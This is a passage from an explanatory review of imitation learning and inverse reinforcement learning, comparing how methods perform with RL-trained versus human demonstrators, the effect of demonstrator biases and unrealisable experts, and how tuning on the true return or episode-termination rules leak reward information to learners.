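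The method that assumed Boltzmann behaviour earned 90.7% with the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator and 73.9% with the deterministic one. A method's score could therefore change considerably depending on whether researchers record an RL-trained expert by sampling its actions or by always taking the most likely one, even though the expert's goal and skill are the same.

Learning the demonstrator's way of planning did best on average, but it needed extra information. Without any assumptions about how the demonstrator plans, the reward can't be inferred from behaviour, because any reward fits any behaviour under some way of planning. For example, a demonstrator who maximises a reward acts the same as one who minimises its negative. To get around this, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, using 7,000 policies and their true rewards, then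 used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. True rewards are easy to supply for simulated people, but real people's rewards are usually unknown.

In some cases, the network's inaccuracy also hurt performance more than its flexibility helped. With an optimal demonstrator, an almost exact planning procedure earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the learned planner. The almost exact procedure still did badly when its assumption was wrong, earning only 8.7% with the Boltzmann demonstrator.

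Chan and colleagues found that biases do much more harm when the aim is to identify the reward. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including myopia, optimism and loss aversion, by altering the value-iteration update. In one set of tests, an observer used Bayes' rule to infer which of 64 possible rewards a demonstrator had. If the observer assumed that a biased demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored the demonstration.

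On one grid, a myopic demonstrator walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond its planning horizon. An observer that models the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational assumes that its choice took both rewards into account, so it infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

The two studies differ in their demonstrators and in what they measured. An agent on one of Shah and colleagues' grids can do well by learning only which square is best, while Chan and colleagues' observer has to judge the other rewards too. Good performance on the original task is therefore weak evidence that a method can infer the reward itself from biased demonstrators.

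### When a bias helps

An expert's bias can make its reward easier to infer if the observer knows the bias. In Chan and colleagues' random tasks, every kind of irrationality except loss aversion (modelled together with reduced sensitivity to large rewards) had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did.

They found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge between two others. The driver had one of four rewards, which differed in how much they rewarded speed. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. A driver that planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake the car in front if its reward for speed was high enough, and otherwise merged.

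The observer's log loss, a measure of error, was 1.38 for the seven-step driver. Guessing evenly among four rewards gives ln 4, or 1.39, so the observer had learned almost nothing. For the three-step driver, the log loss was 0.69, equivalent to narrowing four equally likely rewards to two. Another IRL method estimated a single reward, whose cosine similarity to the true reward was 0.999 for the three-step driver and 0.35 for the seven-step driver.

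An expert that plays extremely well may be a poor choice for testing reward inference, because its behaviour can be the same under many different rewards. Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act myopically when they demonstrate a task.

The benefit depends on knowing the bias, which is automatic in a simulation but difficult with people, who have several biases at once. Approximate knowledge may be enough, since in many of the tests an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

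### Can the learner copy the expert at all?

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that much of the theory of imitation learning assumes the expert is realisable. This means that the learner's policy class, the set of policies it could learn, contains the expert's policy. With enough data and computation, a learner can copy a realisable expert perfectly, but some error will always remain if the expert isn't realisable.

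An RL-trained expert usually comes close to meeting this condition because it receives the same inputs as the learner, controls the same simulated body, and often uses the same type of neural network. When the networks match, some setting of the learner's weights would reproduce the expert exactly.

A human demonstrator often does not meet the condition. A driver at a junction understands hand gestures that a car's software may not recognise, and a person's joints and limbs differ from a humanoid robot's. Even when a person demonstrates by operating a robot remotely, that robot may move slightly differently from the learner's because of wear or manufacturing differences.

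Espinosa-Dice and colleagues analysed a form of IRL in which the learner starts its practice from states in the expert's recordings. With unlimited expert data, the learner's shortfall in return is at most

H·ε_Π + H²·ε + H·√(ln|R| / n),

where H is the number of steps in an episode. The second term comes from imperfect RL, with error ε. The third comes from learning the reward over n rounds from a set of |R| candidates. More computation reduces both. The first term depends on ε_Π, which measures how far the learner's policy class falls short of the best available improvements in the states the expert visits. Neither computation nor further demonstrations can reduce it. Earlier analyses of this kind of IRL left the term out by assuming a realisable expert.

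ε_Π is small if the learner can do about as well as the expert, even without matching the expert's every action. For example, a robot that can't jump high enough to dunk a basketball might still score with a lay-up.

The paper also shows how to create an unrealisable expert in simulation. In one experiment, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal in a maze, but a barrier in the learner's maze blocked the expert's route. In others, the learner's robot had different limb lengths and joint ranges from the expert's. Behavioural cloning did poorly in all of them. The IRL learner improved fastest when it practised from states it could reach itself, and in the blocked maze it was the only interactive learner that succeeded.

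In these experiments, the reachable states came from the best policy available to the learner. A researcher would not normally have that policy, since the goal is to find it. But the set-up requires little more than a change to the simulator, so researchers could add it to the standard benchmarks.

### Experts that see more than the learner

An RL-trained expert can also be impossible to copy if it has information that the learner lacks. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which an agent chooses one of four doors. The first has a combination lock and hides a reward of 1. The other three are unlocked. One, chosen at random each episode, hides a reward of 2, and the others carry a penalty of 2.

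An expert that knows where the reward is opens the right door every time and earns 2. The learner sees only that the expert opens each of the unlocked doors a third of the time, so it learns to pick one at random. Its average return is

(2 − 2 − 2) / 3 = −0.67.

An agent that lacks the expert's knowledge does best by learning the combination and earning 1, but the expert never touches the lock. A learner that copies the expert as accurately as its information allows does worse than if it had opened no door.

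Weihs and colleagues use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the expert's policy and the one the learner ends up with. They prove that a learner trained by behavioural cloning averages the expert's behaviour over all situations that look the same to the learner. More demonstrations of the same kind only make its estimate of that average more precise.

An expert that sees more than the learner may also fail to demonstrate how to look for information. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. An expert that knows which end walks straight there. A learner that sees only nearby squares should walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, but the expert never demonstrates this because it never needs to search. The cloned learner averages the expert's moves across both cases, so it moves left or right at random until an end comes into view.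 In a two-dimensional version of the task, Weihs and colleagues found that learners did better with experts whose field of view was closer to their own.

An IRL method with the learner's restricted view would also infer the wrong preferences for this expert. In that view, the expert goes left half the time and right half the time from the same position, so the earlier formula would give an inferred gap of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, as if the expert had no preference between the two directions.

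Researchers sometimes create an imitation gap deliberately. For legged robots, they often train an expert in simulation with information that a real robot's sensors cannot provide, because the extra information makes the task easier to learn. They then train a second policy to imitate the expert using only the sensor readings. Standard benchmarks mostly avoid this gap by giving the expert and the learner the same observations, so they don't test how well a method works when a human demonstrator notices more than the robot does.

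## Do results from RL-trained experts hold for human demonstrations?

An unrealistic RL-trained expert does little harm if methods rank the same with its demonstrations as with human ones. Few studies have tested the same methods on both kinds of demonstration. In the two large studies that did, some rankings changed with the demonstrator, although neither study isolated the effect of the demonstrator being human.

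### The same tasks with two demonstrators

Orsini and colleagues compared design choices in adversarial imitation on ten combinations of task and demonstrator. Eight used an RL-trained expert, and two used recordings of humans. The two human-demonstrated tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail in Adroit, were also tested with an RL-trained expert, so any difference between the two versions of a task must come from the demonstrations.

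Changing one hyperparameter at a time can give misleading results, because the best value of one often depends on another. For example, a discriminator without regularisation worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Someone who tested it only at ordinary learning rates would overestimate the value of regularisation. Orsini and colleagues therefore sampled whole configurations at random. Their first experiment varied 57 hyperparameters, with 12,083 configurations for each of the ten combinations. They then removed clearly poor options and ran a main experiment with 43 hyperparameters and 25,334 configurations for each combination.

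They judged each option, such as a particular reward function, by the 95th percentile of the scores of all agents trained with it. A researcher who tries 13 random configurations has about an even chance of finding at least one that good, since 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51. The results therefore compare options after modest tuning.

Their normalised scores cannot be compared between demonstrators because the reference returns differ. On the door task, the RL-trained expert's return was 2,882 and the human's was 796. On the hammer task, they were 12,794 and 3,071. The table puts both kinds of learner on the RL-trained expert's scale, using returns at the end of training in the main experiment.

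| Configuration | Door, agent data | Door, human data | Hammer, agent data | Hammer, human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 0.72 | 0.07 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| 95th percentile | 0.91 | 0.24 | 1.26 | 0.29 |
| 99th percentile | 1.04 | 0.66 | 1.37 | 0.78 |
| Best | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.45 | 1.42 |

The best configurations did nearly as well with human data as with agent data, but far fewer configurations did well with human data. A configuration at the 90th percentile nearly solved the door task with agent data and did even better on the hammer task, but was barely better than random with human data. A researcher who tuned a method on agent data could easily conclude that it needs little tuning.

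### Which choices changed?

The best reward function depended on the demonstrator. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert, the two main candidates are

AIRL reward = ln D − ln(1 − D)

GAIL reward = −ln(1 − D).

The AIRL reward worked best with RL-trained experts, provided that the set-up corrected for differences in episode length. The GAIL reward worked best with human demonstrations.

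Several choices about the discriminator changed as well:

- Regularisation helped more with human data. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, was among the best regularisers on every task with an RL-trained expert. On the two human tasks, a method called PUGAIL did better. It assumes that some of the learner's behaviour is already as good as the expert's, so it doesn't train the discriminator to reject all of it.
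- Smaller discriminators with lower learning rates worked better with human data. With RL-trained experts, the number of units in the hidden layer made little difference unless it was very small.
- Showing the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states usually helped with RL-trained experts. With human data, the discriminator did better without the actions.

Orsini and colleagues suggest that a discriminator can overfit more easily to a person's quirks than to an RL policy's, which would explain the first two differences.

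A discriminator with one hidden layer gave the best results on all ten combinations, whether the demonstrations came from RL-trained agents or people, and discount factors between 0.97 and 0.99 worked well throughout. But the values the paper recommends for general use include the AIRL reward, spectral normalisation and a discriminator that sees actions, all of which suit RL-trained experts better than human demonstrators. This is unsurprising, since eight of the ten combinations had an RL-trained expert. Other researchers using a benchmark with the same mix would arrive at the same defaults.

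### Why might the GAIL reward suit human data?

Orsini and colleagues explain the result through the measures of mismatch that the two rewards minimise. With a perfect discriminator, the AIRL reward minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the learner's distribution over states, π, and the expert's, E:

KL(π‖E) = Σ π(s) ln( π(s) / E(s) ).

If the learner ever visits a state that the expert never visits, E(s) is zero and the divergence is infinite. The GAIL reward minimises the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with their average, M:

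JS(π, E) = ½ KL(π‖M) + ½ KL(E‖M).

Since M includes half of each distribution, the ratio inside the logarithm never exceeds 2, so the JS divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

The difference matters when the learner cannot match the expert exactly. In the human recordings, the demonstrator decided when the task was finished, but the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. Suppose a person opens the door in 120 steps and stops. A learner that copies those 120 steps must still do something for the other 80, which are 40% of its episode. The table shows the two divergences for different shares of time that the expert spends in the states the learner visits during those 80 steps.

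| Expert's share of time in those states | KL divergence | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.01% | 3.0 | 0.16 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.16 |

Under the KL divergence, a mismatch that the learner can't avoid may outweigh everything else, so the learner might sacrifice part of the task to reduce it. The JS divergence keeps the penalty for that mismatch small, so the learner can still gain by copying the rest.

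The rewards for single steps follow the same pattern. If the discriminator assigns a 99% probability that a step came from the expert, both rewards are 4.6. If it assigns a 99% probability that the step came from the learner, the AIRL reward is −4.6 and the GAIL reward is 0.01. As that probability approaches 100%, the AIRL reward keeps falling, whereas the GAIL reward cannot fall below zero.

This explanation is plausible, but Orsini and colleagues suspected it and did not test it separately. A real discriminator is never perfect, so the penalties are finite in practice. The GAIL reward is always positive, which can encourage a learner to prolong its episodes. That cannot be the explanation here, because the learner cannot change the length of episodes on the door and hammer tasks.

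### Is the difference due to people or to the recordings?

Orsini and colleagues conclude from these results that "artificial demonstrations are not a good proxy for human data", but warn that generalising from two tasks is hard. Both tasks use the same simulated hand, and the human recordings apparently came from one operator. The very large number of training runs makes chance differences between them unimportant, but cannot show whether another person's recordings would have given the same result.

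The human and agent recordings also differ for reasons mostly unrelated to how people move. The operator could end an episode, which the learner could not, and some demonstrations ran longer than the learner's 200 steps. The operator was also not trying to maximise the true reward exactly. On the door task, for example, the reward is highest when the door is fully open, but a person might stop slightly earlier. Some hammer demonstrations had such low returns that they were probably failures.

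Other differences do come from the demonstrator being human. A person may pause to think, so the most common recorded action in a state is to do nothing and the action that matters is rare. A person may also act differently each time they are in the same state, or base an action on something that happened earlier. RL-trained experts usually choose their actions based on the current state alone.

Orsini and colleagues attribute the greater need for regularisation to the quirks of human behaviour. They suspect that hiding the actions helps because the episode lengths force the learner to make similar movements at a different speed from the demonstrator's. Either the quirks or the episode lengths could explain the preference for the GAIL reward, since both make an exact match impossible.

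To separate the two causes, researchers could let an RL-trained expert end its episode once the door is open, then repeat the comparison. If the GAIL reward became the better choice for this expert too, the recording procedure would be enough to explain the change. The result would still matter in practice, because people normally stop demonstrating a task when they think they have finished, but researchers could then reproduce the problem without recruiting human demonstrators.

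The comparison may also understate the difference between people and agents, because the RL-trained experts for the Adroit tasks started as policies trained to imitate human demonstrations.

### Robot-arm data: a change in the ranking

When people replaced SAC checkpoints as the demonstrators on the can task, the offline RL algorithm BCQ fell behind behavioural cloning. That reversal was part of a larger comparison, in which Mandlekar and colleagues tested six algorithms on recordings from the checkpoints, from one skilled operator and from six operators of varied skill. All six learn from a fixed recording without practice. One is ordinary behavioural cloning (BC), and the others work as follows:

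- BC-RNN is behavioural cloning with a recurrent network, which remembers recent states.
- HBC first predicts a state to aim for, then chooses actions to reach it.
- BCQ estimates the value of actions but considers only those similar to the recorded ones.
- CQL, another offline RL algorithm, lowers its value estimates for actions that are not in the recording.
- IRIS combines value estimates with a memory of earlier states.

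The last three also use a reward for completing the task. The table shows how often each algorithm succeeded at moving a can into a bin.

| Algorithm | SAC checkpoints | One skilled operator | Six operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 65% | 95% | 86% |
| BC-RNN | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| HBC | 41% | 100% | 91% |
| BCQ | 75% | 89% | 63% |
| CQL | 1% | 38% | 22% |
| IRIS | 48% | 100% | 93% |

BCQ ranked first with the SAC agents' data but fifth with both human datasets. HBC ranked fifth with the agents' data but tied for first with the skilled operator's data. A researcher who had only the agents' data would have chosen BCQ. With the data from six people, BCQ failed more than a third of the time, while BC-RNN succeeded every time.

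The machine and human datasets also differed in size and in how often the demonstrations failed. Mandlekar and colleagues recorded 300 episodes from each of 13 checkpoints, or 585,000 steps. Most of these checkpoints never completed the task, and the last few succeeded 70–80% of the time. The six operators provided 300 demonstrations in total, averaging 209 steps each, or about 63,000 steps. The less skilled operators mainly took longer. When most of the recordings are failures, an algorithm that uses rewards has an obvious advantage over imitation, because the rewards indicate which recordings to copy.

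In a further experiment that partly addresses this problem, an experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one that put the can in the bin and one that threw it out of reach. BCQ succeeded 45% of the time with this data, compared with 64% for behavioural cloning and 75% for IRIS. So mixing successes with failures is not enough to make BCQ outperform behavioural cloning. But the dataset was small and the failures were deliberate, so the result does not show how BCQ would perform with thousands of ordinary human failures.

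Memory also helped more with human data. On the can task, replacing ordinary cloning with BC-RNN raised the success rate by 4 percentage points with the agents' data and 14 with the six operators' data. With data from only the two least skilled operators, the rate rose from 57% to 92%. The larger gains with human data fit the idea that people act on more than the current state, although slow or clumsy demonstrations could also make memory useful. On a harder task, in which two arms pass a hammer, BC-RNN raised the rate from 11% to 65% with data from operators of mixed skill, but there is no agent data for that task to compare.

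Some methods depend on differences between demonstrators, which data from a single agent doesn't contain. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, model how skilled each demonstrator is in each state, so that their method relies more on people where they are skilled. It outperformed the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, which included human robot-control and chess data. They prove that their model fits the data better than behavioural cloning does unless all the demonstrators follow the same policy. The usual benchmark has only one RL-trained expert, so it could not reveal the method's advantage.

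### Can agents provide better training data than people?

Since late 2024, several robotics studies have instead used RL-trained experts to improve general-purpose robot policies. These policies are usually vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers normally fine-tune them on human demonstrations, using a form of behavioural cloning. The new studies replace some or all of those demonstrations with recordings of RL agents.

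Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RLDG*, compared demonstrations from RL agents and people on a real robot arm. They trained an agent on each task for one to three hours, until it succeeded every time, and recorded its successful episodes. They then fine-tuned two general-purpose models, OpenVLA and Octo, on either these recordings or the same number of successful demonstrations by people controlling the arm with a 3D mouse.

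The agents' data gave better results on every task. OpenVLA's success rate rose by 33 percentage points for inserting an object into a board and by 23 for plugging in connectors. With one type of connector, OpenVLA needed 45 agent episodes to succeed every time, compared with 300 human ones. Xu and colleagues also tried a connector that was not in the training data. OpenVLA succeeded every time after training on 150 agent episodes but only 90% of the time after training on 900 human ones.

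They then tested whether the agent's recordings were better because of the states it visited or the actions it took in them. They kept the states from human demonstrations of the insertion task and replaced each action with the one the agent would have taken. This closed most of the gap, so the actions mattered more than the states. Near the insertion point, the agent usually made large movements in the right direction, while people made small movements that favoured the right direction only slightly.

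The agent's data also introduced a new type of error. When the task was to place an object in a bowl, models trained on the agent's recordings sometimes dropped the object too early, and it bounced out. The agent had learned to work quickly and let go as soon as the object cleared the rim. The models copied this quick release without the precise timing it requires.

### Agents differ from each other as well as from people

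*Beyond Human Demonstrations* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares human demonstrations with recordings from two kinds of RL agent on LIBERO, a benchmark of 130 simulated manipulation tasks. One is an ordinary PPO agent with a Gaussian policy, which adds normally distributed noise to its actions. The other is a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a short sequence of movements. The table shows the success rates of a vision-language-action model trained on each source.

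| LIBERO task set | Human data | Gaussian agent | Diffusion agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 73.4% | 80.4% | 83.4% |
| Object | 92.0% | 61.8% | 99.0% |
| Goal | 83.2% | 82.4% | 83.8% |
| Long | 66.0% | 47.0% | 63.0% |
| LIBERO-90 | 68.6% | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Average | 76.6% | 69.3% | 81.9% |

On average, the usefulness of the data differed more between the two agents than between the diffusion agent and the humans. A study of only one type of agent therefore can't establish how RL-generated data in general compare with human data.

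Yang and colleagues also counted 3,007 steps in 4,500 human demonstrations in which the arm was nearly still and the gripper did not change, which they interpreted as hesitation. Neither agent's demonstrations contained any such steps. But the human demonstrations averaged fewer than one each, so these pauses probably explain little of the difference in training results.

The diffusion agent also finished tasks in the fewest steps, moved most smoothly and varied least between attempts. The Gaussian agent's movements were jerkier than the human ones. RL therefore doesn't automatically produce a smooth, consistent demonstrator.

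An RL agent's consistency can also be a weakness. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, found that their RL agent's recordings were efficient but covered few situations. They therefore let the general-purpose model start each episode and had the agent take over after a random number of steps. The resulting recordings show how to recover from the model's mistakes.

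They compared the three sources by having a real robot arm pick up a cube. The model succeeded in all 30 trials after training on the recovery data, in 16 after training on ordinary agent data and in 10 after training on human data. The difference between 16 and 10 could easily be due to chance. The models trained on ordinary agent data or human data often pushed the cube into a corner where the gripper got stuck, a situation that appeared in neither set of recordings. All three sources gave perfect results on a second task, inserting a peg.

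Human data kept some advantages. Xiao and colleagues found that human demonstrations worked better than their recovery data when they tested whether a model could move from short tasks to longer ones. Yang and colleagues trained models on LIBERO-90 and tested them on unfamiliar tasks. The success rate was 1.5% with human data, 2.1% with the diffusion agent's data and 5.2% with both. These rates are low, but they suggest that the two sources may complement each other.

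Other machine-made demonstrations can be much worse than human ones. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) generated demonstrations with guidance from a large language model instead of an RL agent. With the same policy, training budget and number of episodes, models trained on this data succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, compared with 97.7% for models trained on human data. The robot moved differently in the two datasets, but the demonstrations were about equally varied in the one group of tasks for which the paper reports a comparison.

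The RL agents in the other studies also learned partly from people. Xu and colleagues started each agent's training with 20 human demonstrations and used an RL method that lets people intervene. Yang and colleagues first trained their diffusion policy to copy people. These experiments therefore compare human demonstrations with those of agents that had already learned from people. An agent trained from scratch might behave less like a person.

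### Good training data can make a poor test

The robotics results do not contradict those of Orsini and colleagues. Demonstrations used to train a capable robot don't need to look human as long as they train it well, but a researcher choosing a method to use with human demonstrators needs test data on which the methods rank in the same order as they would on human data.

Suppose method A succeeds 90% of the time when trained on an agent's demonstrations and 50% when trained on human ones, while method B succeeds 80% and 70% of the time. Both methods do better with the agent's data, but a researcher who tested them only on that data would choose A, even though B works better with human demonstrations.

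An RL agent that acts decisively and solves the task the same way each time is easy to learn from, but its demonstrations can be a poor test of whether a method will work with human ones. They contain few of the hesitations and changes of strategy that the method would have to handle with people. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that RL may find strategies that a person would not demonstrate.

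When one source of demonstrations trains algorithms better than another, the ranking of the algorithms may or may not change. On the can task, five of the six algorithms did better with data from six people than with the agents' data, and the ranking changed. When Xu and colleagues had a robot place an object in a bowl, the agent's data gave better results, but OpenVLA beat Octo with both sources. OpenVLA succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with the agent's data and 16 with human data, while Octo succeeded in 4 and 1.

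Even if the ranking holds, results from an agent's demonstrations can give the wrong idea of how many human demonstrations a method needs. In the connector experiment, 45 demonstrations from the agent were enough, but the same model needed more than six times as many from humans.

The training advantage also depends on having a reward. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise success and used its output as the reward, but they acknowledge that a suitable reward may be hard to specify for some tasks.

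Researchers who need many demonstrations can generate them from a smaller set of human ones instead of training an RL expert. *Physical AI* describes MimicGen, a system that adapted about 200 human demonstrations to new scenes, objects and robot arms to produce more than 50,000. Policies trained on the generated demonstrations performed about as well as policies trained on additional human ones. Adapted demonstrations keep human habits, which may make them a more realistic test than demonstrations from an RL-trained expert. But MimicGen adds no new strategies and discards failed attempts, so its demonstrations vary less than the same number collected from different people would.

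## Can the true reward reach the learner by other routes?

A learner can still benefit from the true reward after the rewards are deleted from a recording, even if it never receives a reward signal. Researchers usually choose the learner's hyperparameters by looking at its true return. The simulator may end an episode when the robot falls over, which gives the learner evidence that falling matters. A video game may display the score.

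### Tuning on the true return

Imitation algorithms are sensitive to their hyperparameters, so researchers typically train many versions, measure the true return of each and report the best. The true reward therefore affects the reported results, even though it isn't used in training. Hussenot and colleagues object that anyone who could measure the true return on a new task could train an agent on the reward directly and would not need imitation.

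They measured how much the practice matters for three algorithms: behavioural cloning, an adversarial method similar to GAIL, and PWIL, which uses RL to bring the learner's distribution of states and actions closer to the expert's. They used nine tasks, five with Gym robots and four with the Adroit hand. For each algorithm and task, they trained 100 random configurations with five seeds each, making 13,500 agents in all.

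They then simulated practitioners who could afford only 25 configurations. Each practitioner received a random 25 of the 100, picked the policy that looked best by some criterion, and got whatever true return that policy had. Some used the true return as the criterion. The others had to use a substitute:

- Action error is the average squared difference between the learner's action and the expert's in the recorded states.
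- State distance is the Wasserstein distance between the states the learner visits and those in the recording. Roughly, it measures how far one would have to move the points in one set to turn it into the other.
- Random network distillation trains a network on the expert's data to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The error is small on data like the expert's and larger elsewhere, so a small error on the learner's episodes suggests that it stays where the expert went.
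- Imitation return is the learner's return under the reward that its own algorithm generates. Behavioural cloning has no such reward.

State distance worked best for all three algorithms. Using it to choose both the algorithm and the settings produced policies that scored about as well as the demonstrations on both groups of tasks. Action error did worse, probably because it doesn't measure where the actions lead. Random network distillation worked well on the Gym tasks but not on Adroit. Imitation return was usually worse still. In adversarial imitation the discriminator keeps changing, so a return of 500 in one run may not mean the same as 500 in another.

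On the Adroit tasks, all three algorithms scored much lower when practitioners had to use a substitute for the true return than when they could see it. Hussenot and colleagues conclude that published scores may greatly overestimate how well an algorithm would do on a task without a reward.

Selecting policies by true return can even raise a score above the expert's, as happened with the cloned pen-turning policies. Suppose there are 500 policies (25 configurations, each saved at 20 points in training), all as good as the expert. If their measured returns vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5%, the best of the 500 will appear to beat the expert by about 15%. Real policies differ in quality and are not independent, but the best measured return will still tend to be too high.

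All the demonstrations in this study came from RL-trained agents, so the study does not establish that state distance would work as well with human demonstrations. When people solve a task in several ways, no single good strategy matches their recorded demonstrations. Using state distance also assumes that the demonstrator is worth copying. A learner that ran faster than a poor demonstrator, as T-REX's did, would visit different states and might look like a failure.

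### Choosing a checkpoint from recordings alone

To calculate state distance, researchers have to run every candidate policy, which is slow and sometimes unsafe on a real robot. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, propose a way to rank a policy's checkpoints using only a fixed set of recorded successes. At each recorded state, their method compares the policy's action with the recorded one and divides the difference by a threshold. The threshold is higher where the recorded actions vary more between similar states. A difference within the threshold scores 1, and a larger one scores

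exp(1 − difference / threshold).

RACE keeps a running product of these scores during the episode and averages it over time. Suppose a policy makes a single error in a 100-step recording, and the error is 3.3 times the threshold, which gives that step a score of 0.1. If the error comes at step 21, the overall score is (20 + 80 × 0.1)/100 = 0.28, but if it comes at step 81, the score is 0.82. An early error lowers the score more because the policy would probably have left the recorded path, so its later agreement with the recording means little.

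Average action error is a poor guide to task success, as an experiment by Kim and colleagues illustrates. They took a policy that puts a lid on a box and added either slight noise throughout or stronger noise only while the robot aligned the lid. Both changes increased the average action error by about 2.5%, but the success rate fell by 4 percentage points with the slight noise and 40 with the stronger noise. The RACE score fell by 1% and 53%, respectively.

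They also tested RACE on eight simulated two-armed tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. The table shows the rank correlation between each criterion and the measured success rate, using recordings from three sources. A negative number means the criterion tended to rank worse checkpoints above better ones.

| Criterion | Held-out demonstrations | Another policy's successes | The same policy with added noise |
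|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Distance from the expert's actions in nearby states | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Training loss on the recordings | 0.52 | −0.10 | −0.47 |
| Action error | −0.22 | −0.06 | 0.30 |

Kim and colleagues tuned RACE's settings for each task. With the same settings on every task, its average correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.69. The lower figure is probably a better estimate of how RACE would perform on a new task, where nobody has success rates to tune against, and it is still well above the next-best criterion's average of 0.48.

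In 1,800 trials on a real robot arm, RACE's rankings again agreed with success better than the alternatives did. The demonstrations came from people operating the arm remotely, whereas the earlier study had no human demonstrators. But the trials tested RACE only for choosing between checkpoints of policies trained by imitating recorded actions. Nobody has shown that RACE can choose the settings of an adversarial method. Kim and colleagues say that the checkpoints RACE selects still need testing on the robot.

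### What a method can do at its best

Tuning on the true return is defensible because a researcher testing whether a new kind of discriminator is an improvement may not want the result to depend on a badly chosen learning rate. Choosing settings by true return shows what each method can do at its best. A failure is then particularly informative, because no other way of choosing among the same settings would have made the method succeed.

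But some methods gain far more from this help than others. Hussenot and colleagues also chose settings by the true return on one task and used them on another. A practitioner could legitimately do this, because benchmark tasks with known rewards are available to everyone. In the table, the first number in each cell is the normalised score with settings chosen on the task itself. The second is the average score with settings borrowed from each of the other eight tasks. They chose the checkpoint by state distance in both cases, so the scores can be lower than with full use of the true return.

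| Task | Behavioural cloning | Adversarial imitation | PWIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 1.05 / 1.01 | 1.04 / 0.50 | 1.01 / 0.39 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.55 / 0.29 | 1.06 / 0.97 | 1.03 / 0.73 |
| Humanoid | 0.65 / 0.39 | 1.10 / 0.17 | 1.32 / 0.58 |

On the door task, the three methods score almost the same when tuned on that task, but only behavioural cloning keeps its score with settings tuned elsewhere. On Humanoid, using settings tuned elsewhere drops adversarial imitation from well above behavioural cloning to less than half of behavioural cloning's score. Some of the loss is due to chance, since a configuration that did well in one run may do worse in the next. Even so, the method that does best after tuning on the true return may be a bad choice for a task that has no reward.

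Choosing settings by state distance on the new task worked better than borrowing them, even when the borrowed settings had the best average over all the other tasks in the suite. Researchers with an RL-trained expert could therefore report one score tuned on the true return and another tuned on state distance. The gap would measure how much the method depends on having the reward for tuning, and they can calculate it only if the task has a known reward.

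### A payment for staying alive

The true reward can also reach the learner through the rule that ends an episode. Hopper's episodes stop when the robot falls and otherwise run for 1,000 steps. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found that this rule can give the learner some of the guidance that the discriminator is supposed to provide.

Here D is again high for steps that look like the expert's. The GAIL reward, −ln(1 − D), is never negative, and the learner receives nothing after an episode ends. If the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every step, each step gives a reward of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The total reward is then 693 for an episode of 1,000 steps and 69 for one of 100 steps, so RL will train the robot to stay upright even without any information from the demonstrations.

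Kostrikov and colleagues ran this experiment on Hopper, with an untrained discriminator fixed at 0.5. The learner reached a true return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and outscored behavioural cloning. Hopper's true reward includes a bonus for every step the robot survives, and a positive reward in episodes that can end early gives the learner much the same incentive to survive.

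The alternative reward ln D has the opposite bias. At D = 0.5, the learner receives −0.69 per step, so it maximises its return by falling over at once. The AIRL reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), is zero at D = 0.5. Early in training, however, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert. If D = 0.1, the reward is −2.2 per step, and the learner again gains by ending the episode.

Each bias helps on some tasks and hurts on others. In one example, an expert walks from A to B and then to a goal, where the episode ends, while a learner walks from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. With the best possible discriminator for these two paths, the GAIL reward is 0.69 for each step from A to B, 1.10 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the learner's detour earns 2.44 in total, more than the 1.78 for the expert's path.

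*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas using demonstrations from RL-trained experts. The table shows the normalised scores for four of them. Episodes can end early in Hopper, Walker2d and Ant but have a fixed length in HalfCheetah and Reacher.

| Reward | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
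| −ln(1 − D) | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| ln D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| exp(D) | 0.56 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

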